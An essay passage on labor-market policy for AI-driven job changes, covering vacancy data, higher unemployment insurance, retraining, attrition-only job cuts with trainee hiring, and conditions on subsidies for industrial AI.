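Some preparations would help whether the country runs short of workers or of jobs, and better data is the cheapest of these. The Labor Department already counts vacancies. If it also recorded the pay offered and how long each job stayed open, officials could distinguish a lasting shortage from vacancies that persist because employers pay too little. The Hawley–Warner bill would count positions that employers chose not to refill, which would reveal job losses that don't appear in layoff notices.

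Stronger unemployment insurance costs little if the layoffs never come. Robusto (2025) suggests in *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect* that it replace about 75 percent of lost wages instead of about 50. Someone who earned $1,000 a week now gets at most about $500 a week for 26 weeks, or $13,000. At 75 percent for 52 weeks, the maximum would be $39,000. The government would pay that much only to people who stayed out of work for a year, although longer benefits lead some people to search more slowly.

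The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* prefers unemployment insurance to a special program because "we don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." A general program avoids arguments over whether AI, imports or a recession cost someone a job, which mattered in the case of robots and Trade Adjustment Assistance. But unemployment insurance generally requires a work history, so it doesn't help graduates who never get hired. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that its designers never meant it for long, widespread job losses or for retraining. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* would combine higher benefits with several kinds of training, because nobody knows which skills will last.

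Training and insurance are designed for displaced workers who will eventually find other jobs. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) warns that if AI can replace people across most of the economy, retraining and help with moving may not restore full employment. Governments would then have to consider how fast companies introduce AI.

Agreements to cut jobs only through attrition are useful partly because they test the shortage argument. An employer who really cannot find workers gives up almost nothing by promising not to lay any off. Suppose a bank has 1,000 clerks, 8 percent of whom leave each year, and AI will let it manage with 800. If it stops hiring, it reaches 800 in a little under three years without dismissing anyone, but young people find no openings there. If the bank instead agrees to hire 20 trainees a year, its staff falls to 940, 885, 834 and then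 787, so the change takes about one year longer and roughly 80 trainees are hired.

Few American employers would sign such an agreement unprompted, and unions represent only about 6 percent of private-sector workers. Governments have some leverage over employers without unions. Manufacturers that cite a lack of workers are asking Congress to help them buy industrial AI, and Congress could limit the money to companies that promise no layoffs and take on a minimum number of trainees.
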